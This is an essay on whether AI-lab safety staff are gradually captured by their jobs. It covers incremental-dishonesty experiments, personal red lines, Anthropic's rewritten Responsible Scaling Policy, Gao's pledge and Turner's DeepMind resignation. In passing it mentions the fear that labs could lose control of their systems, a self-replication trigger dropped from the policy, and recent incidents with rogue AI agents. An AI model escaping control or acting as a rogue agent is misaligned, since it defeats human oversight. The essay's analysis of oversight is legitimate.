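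In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and concluded that the best they could do was focus on making their own work as safe as possible. Some did so even though they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, describes something similar. He writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of the systems they are building. Evan Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. Safety researchers Benton knows at several companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take over if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.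 Benton left for METR because he thinks politicians will lack the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see how advanced it is. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He does not suggest that the job had corrupted him or his colleagues.

If Coxon and Benton are right, people who work at Anthropic do not reliably come to think that AI is safe, so the simplest version of the critics' claim is wrong about Anthropic. But the job doesn't require them to think so. Someone who is frightened of AI can keep building it if she believes that stopping would achieve nothing because others would carry on. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead, although he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast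 its competitors.

Such a belief is convenient for someone who wants to keep her job, so it is reasonable to suspect rationalisation. It may also be true. Many employees probably held it before they applied, since it is a common argument for having a careful company at the frontier. The employees who signed July's open letter, which asked for the means to pace AI development, evidently don't all think the race is beyond anyone's control.

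### Experiments on small steps

Psychologists have tested whether people accept misconduct more readily when it grows gradually. In one of four experiments, David Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave 73 students three rounds of maths problems and let them mark their own answers and pay themselves from an envelope (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*). One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. A second group earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50. For the third group, the rate rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. The researchers used hidden codes on the papers to identify who had cheated. The students whose stakes rose gradually cheated at double the rate of the others.

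Later results conflict. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, review two longer experiments by other teams. In one, lying increased over many rounds. In the other, it decreased until the last round, when people saw a final chance to gain. Wu, Sun and colleagues suspected the difference came from how people were paid. To test this, they asked 76 students to throw a virtual die 20 times and write down the results, with higher numbers earning more. The students believed nobody could check their records. Lying rose steadily when the researchers paid for one round chosen at random, but rose and then fell when they paid for all 20.

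In a further experiment with 130 students, all paid for every round, lying escalated among those dissatisfied with their pay but not among those who were satisfied. Wu and colleagues think people allow themselves a moderate amount of dishonesty and stop once they have enough. If this applied directly to the labs, their well-paid staff would be unlikely to lie more and more, which is a reason to be careful with the analogy.

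In four studies of bribery, Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite of a slippery slope. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* describes a game in which players acted as company bosses competing for a public contract. Some could first invite an official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in half of all tied bids, and then offer him a trip to Paris, which gave them an advantage in every tie. Others could offer the trip straight away. Players were more likely to pay the large bribe when the chance came suddenly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis cautioned that people may be especially reluctant to commit repeated corrupt acts when the decisions follow in quick succession. Decisions at a lab are often months apart, so the finding may not apply there.

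People also differ in how easily they rationalize. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports that excusing past misconduct leads to more of it mainly among people whose identity depends less on being moral. Someone who joined a lab to prevent a catastrophe presumably isn't one of them. However, two of the studies behind this finding used imagined situations.

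None of these experiments closely resembles work at an AI lab. The students knew that cheating was wrong and did it anyway for small sums, usually within a single session and without colleagues to encourage them. A lab employee may sincerely doubt that she is doing anything wrong, and the critics' claim concerns how that doubt develops over several years. The experiments measured what people did, not whether their beliefs about right and wrong changed. They make incremental rationalisation plausible under some conditions but provide no estimate of how often it happens at an AI lab.

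*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, has a design much closer to the lab case. Participants acted as watchdogs, and reportedly criticised cheating less when it grew slowly. But Data Colada, a blog where researchers check the data behind published findings, has published evidence of fraud in four articles that Gino co-authored. That is reason enough to set this study aside, even if its own data are sound.

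### A claim that fits every outcome

Coxon's and Benton's departures show that some employees either kept their judgement or recovered it in time to leave. They reveal little about how common this is, since two people are a tiny fraction of the labs' staff. Employees who stay haven't necessarily lost their judgement, because they may have learned something. According to Nolan, executives at both companies say that more powerful models mostly seem better at doing what users intend, though their failures can be worse. An employee who had seen good data on this might reasonably become less worried. Cotton-Barratt doubts that corruption is inevitable based only on people he has met, some of whom he may like, but Elmore offered no better evidence for her side.

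Critics sometimes put their claim in a form that no employee could disprove. If she becomes less worried, they conclude that the job has changed her. Mowshowitz told Wiblin that if she stays for three years and says she is as worried as ever, "I also just don't believe you". If she quits, they conclude that she has recognized the problem. Elmore suggests the problem can start before the job does, writing that only someone already "frogboiled" would choose a lab job as a way to gain influence. When staying, leaving, changing one's mind and not changing it all count as signs of capture, the term can't distinguish captured employees from free ones.

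Mowshowitz also made a more modest, testable claim that people who join these companies very often leave three years later as different people. Testing it would require asking recruits what they believe and what they would refuse to do when they start, then asking again each year. Similar people who turned down lab jobs would have to answer the same questions, because opinions of AI have also changed outside the labs as the technology has improved. It would count against capture if both groups' views changed in the same way, or if recruits who became less worried at a lab stayed less worried after they had left and sold their shares.

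Carlsmith has started such a record. He published many of his core views about AI before he joined Anthropic, and he intended to keep talking to people who disagree with his colleagues. But he refused to promise that nothing he learned there would move him closer to their views. If he moves closer, readers can compare his new reasons with his old ones and ask whether the new ones would persuade someone who did not work there.

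## Can red lines written in advance protect an employee?

Carlsmith's published views will help other people notice if his opinions change, but they don't oblige him to act if they do. An employee who sets a personal red line commits in advance to resign over a particular event or finding. If she writes it down before joining, she does so without shares in the company, friends there or years of work to justify. She can later compare her judgement with the one she made before the job had influenced her. Mowshowitz considered some lab jobs acceptable only for people willing to quit, and a written line makes that willingness more definite.

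In April 2025 Jason, the commenter who thought people underrate others' influence on them, suggested some precautions for anyone who joins a lab anyway. They could publicly commit to red lines, and to yellow lines at which they would seriously consider leaving. They could live well below their salary and save most of the difference, so that they would not have to stay to keep up their standard of living. They could keep enough friends outside the lab that they would not lose all their support by leaving. They could also plan how to check whether the job was changing them, though Jason didn't know what such a check would look like. He acknowledged that all of these precautions might fail.

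Similarly, Carlsmith wrote that he would try to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments modest enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

### One employee's list

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who joined in 2021, has a written list of red lines. Some are hard lines, which are crossed when a stated event happens, and others are soft lines, which are crossed when he judges that they have been. When a reader asked to see the list, he declined to share all of it but gave four examples. He would quit if he thought Anthropic was on balance bad for the world, or if it abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of its board, without a good replacement. He would also quit if Anthropic severely or willfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy or misled the public about it, or if he lost trust in the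 integrity of the company's leaders. He will not count his pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet.

He wrote some of these lines before he joined and others when a topic came up later, and he gives the RSP and the LTBT as examples of later topics. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of the RSP to September 2023, about two years after he arrived, so half of the published examples reflect his judgement as an employee. Applying any of the four also requires judgement at some point. Even the line about abolishing the trust requires someone to decide whether its replacement is good.

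A reader doubted that the trust exercised much oversight even now, and thought Anthropic's executives had a lot of influence over whom it appointed to the board. Hatfield-Dodds replied that executives may advise the trustees but do not control appointments, that taking away the trust's appointment power would require its consent or extremely difficult legal amendments, and that the trustees received safety reports before each model release. The reader accepted the legal point but still thought the trust had little power in practice. If the reader is right, the trust could become useless without anyone abolishing it, and this red line would never be crossed.

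### What version 3 of the policy changed

The line about the RSP was soon tested, when Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards for any model that passed one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Under an exception in version 2, however, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival had already passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

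Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry measures, Anthropic writes in the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now publishes safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It kept narrower promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can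 make the same argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic said it made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. It also argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

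Elmore had accused Mowshowitz of putting off this subject to spare the company. Five weeks after the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He still preferred an open change to a quiet violation later.

### Can a policy that changes be violated?

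A reader then asked Hatfield-Dodds why he did not count version 3 as a willful violation. Anthropic had followed its own procedure, in which the chief executive and another officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. But the reader saw little value in that procedure if the company was always going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. The reader could not see what would cross the line if this rewrite did not, except Hatfield-Dodds deciding that Anthropic was bad for the world, for which he already had a separate line.

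Hatfield-Dodds answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He gave five examples of a serious violation:

- going ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from rivals' models, without the approval of both the board and the trust
- breaking the promise to delay while Anthropic is in the lead
- putting knowingly misleading content in a risk report
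- hiding too much of a report from its outside reviewers
- retaliating against an employee who reports a breach

He also said he objected to version 2 because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes, not because of its cost. This was partly because governments had done less than he hoped and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. He said he might still leave over a bad amendment if it crossed his red lines on the company's effect on the world or its leaders' integrity.

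Hatfield-Dodds's answer shows that a company can violate a policy it is free to amend, and his examples are specific enough for other people to hold him to. But most of the examples concern honesty and procedure, while the old policy also restricted which models Anthropic could build and release. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Outside those, whether a dangerous release would make him leave now depends mostly on whether he thinks the company does more good than harm overall.

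Another reader asked about the other half of the line, misleading the public. They guessed that most people took the RSP as a promise not to release dangerous systems, and didn't realise that Anthropic could publicly change its mind first. There is good evidence of this misunderstanding. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version inside Anthropic, noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. He also quotes Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the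 lines were, not that they would never move.

At least some of the public was misled, though it is less clear that anyone intended it. Mowshowitz doubts that it was an accident. Before version 3 came out, a reader had asked Hatfield-Dodds whether "severe or willful" also applied to misleading the public. Whether his red line was crossed depends on the answer.

### How a line can fail

Readers who questioned Hatfield-Dodds found one weakness in red lines: the company can change the standard a line refers to. An employee could avoid this by copying the standard into her own list. But if she had promised to leave when Anthropic dropped the safeguards in version 2 of its policy, she would have had to resign in February 2026, perhaps wrongly. Even Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, called the old policy unworkable and thought abandoning it was right. A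 personal line about a model's abilities would also be hard to apply, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds. It would be better to treat any weakening of the policy as one of Jason's yellow lines, which would require her to reconsider her job and write down why she was staying, but not to leave.

A company can also change a great deal through steps too small to cross any red line. None of the critics discussed here makes this objection directly, but it follows from what they say about incremental rationalisation. The RSP's change log has an example. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. That May, the month it first activated its stricter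 safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and few people would resign over any one of these changes.

Some later revisions strengthened the policy. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But in July Anthropic stopped promising the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Other cleared staff still get a version with minimal redactions. An employee who has promised to quit over a misleading report may now find it harder to tell whether a report is misleading. To notice gradual change, she could return each year to the policy that was in force when she joined and ask whether she would have taken the job under the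 current one.

The employee who applies a soft line may also no longer think as they did when they wrote it. The blogger Lovkush, who favours public red lines, expects that some people would post them honestly and later change their minds. Hatfield-Dodds's case shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether an employee's thinking has changed in this way. After more than four years at Anthropic, he approved of a change that relaxed its promises, which is what a critic would predict of a captured employee. But Habryka, who has no such job to defend, also thought the old policy had to be abandoned. The two disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise, and an employee has more reason to be lenient on that question.

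Finally, even an employee who resigns on the day her line is crossed has lent the company her credibility until then, and a public resignation cannot undo what the company gained from it. This too is an inference from the legitimacy effect, though Habryka has made a similar argument about the RSP. He argued that it gave Anthropic's staff "social license" to work there and made people stop bothering them. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalled that in 2022 employees reassured him by citing a commitment not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that after Anthropic abandoned this, the RSP became the reason not to worry. A list of red lines could reassure people in the same way. Outsiders who know that conscientious staff would leave if things went badly wrong may take their staying as a good sign.

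### Gao's pledge

In 2026 Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who had called for the race to slow down, proposed a pledge for safety staff at the labs. They would promise not to do capabilities work, and to take on a project, even one the company called safety work, only if they thought it would do more good than harm. Gao thinks the average safety project at a lab is probably harmful. Staff would also promise to resist the promotions and respect that capabilities work can bring. He later added a promise to keep in touch with people outside the labs whose views on safety they respect, and to let those people criticise their plans. Gao said he had followed roughly these rules throughout his five years at OpenAI. They had kept him, for example, from working directly on improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, though he had many opportunities.

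The pledge covers each new project, so an employee who makes it has more chances to notice small changes than one who promises to resign over some future disaster. But she still has to judge her own work, and one commenter worried that the pledge would give her another motive to convince herself that the work was good.

Another commenter thought the pledge would achieve little, because safety staff at big labs enable capabilities work anyway, and said it was better to quit. A third replied with a version of the replacement argument, that one departure only makes the lab less aware of the risk. This commenter argued that if many had quit earlier, the recent incidents with rogue AI agents would have come about a year later, at labs less willing to disclose them or to support regulation. The second commenter answered that this ignores what people can do after they leave, and that Daniel Kokotajlo,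 a researcher who left OpenAI, did more good by quitting than he could have by staying.

Neither side had measurements. The defender of staying guessed that shaming researchers into leaving might slow progress by 1% and reduce the field's awareness of risk by 10%, but gave no basis for either number. The argument for staying also assumes that worried employees make their colleagues more worried. Elmore thinks the colleagues make the worried employees less worried. If she is right, employees who stay will gradually stop providing the awareness that was supposed to justify staying.

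### The Turner affair

Someone else asked why anyone should expect people to keep Gao's pledge after "the Turner affair". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 after failing to stop Google from selling its AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The broken pledge was one that DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, made in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that Google removed its own bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

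In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, concluded that "pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power". He had drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. More than 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to fight the deal. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms, but Turner wanted him to threaten to leave and believes he never made that threat. After Google signed the deal, Turner argued that people who had made the 2018 pledge could honestly do one of three things: explain how staying was consistent with it, say they no longer held it, or quit. Hassabis maintained that the company's principles had not changed.

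Mowshowitz reported in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026) that only Turner had quit over the deal so far. He did not want Dean to take most of the blame, since Dean had gone further than almost anyone else. The affair is good evidence that people can sign a general pledge and then stay when their employer acts against it, but weaker evidence about personal red lines, because the signatories had not promised to resign if Google sold AI for weapons. A red line that names both the event and the response leaves less room for excuses. Turner doesn't credit his own departure to a list of red lines. He found he could not do any more work once Google had signed. He thinks society cannot rely on people like him and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

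### Checks from outside

Public red lines let other people ask awkward questions. Hatfield-Dodds's readers did, and in response he listed five specific violations that anyone can now watch for. But when Lovkush suggested public lines to an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a party, the researcher expected a checkbox exercise in which people would copy a standard statement with no consequences. Lovkush then proposed that employees post every six months that they had reflected on the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. He thought few would post this without actually reflecting.

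During the conversation, the proposal became a private talk every six months with someone outside the company. The researcher feared an inquisition, so Lovkush offered to hold the talks one to one, on her terms, and to try to understand her views rather than change them. By his account, she ran out of good reasons to refuse. He admits that his memory of the evening is shaky, and he doubted that the talks would happen.

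A regular conversation with an outsider suits soft lines better than a published list does, because the outsider can ask why the employee's reasons have changed since last time. The conversation works only if she is candid and the outsider is willing to press her, and confidentiality could keep her from discussing the most important facts. Gao's promise to keep in touch with outside critics has the same advantages and limits, though Gao set no timetable.

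Giving up equity reduces the money an employee would lose by acting on a red line, but it doesn't help her see that the line has been crossed. In the discussion of Gao's pledge, one commenter proposed that staff give almost everything they earn above about $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity, so that not even a good cause would give them a reason to keep earning. Few people are likely to accept this.

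The reader who doubted the LTBT's influence suggested a check that relies less on an employee's willingness to examine herself. Anthropic could designate someone on its alignment science team to report directly to the trust. Ideally the trust would employ that person, who would hold no shares and could not be fired by Anthropic.
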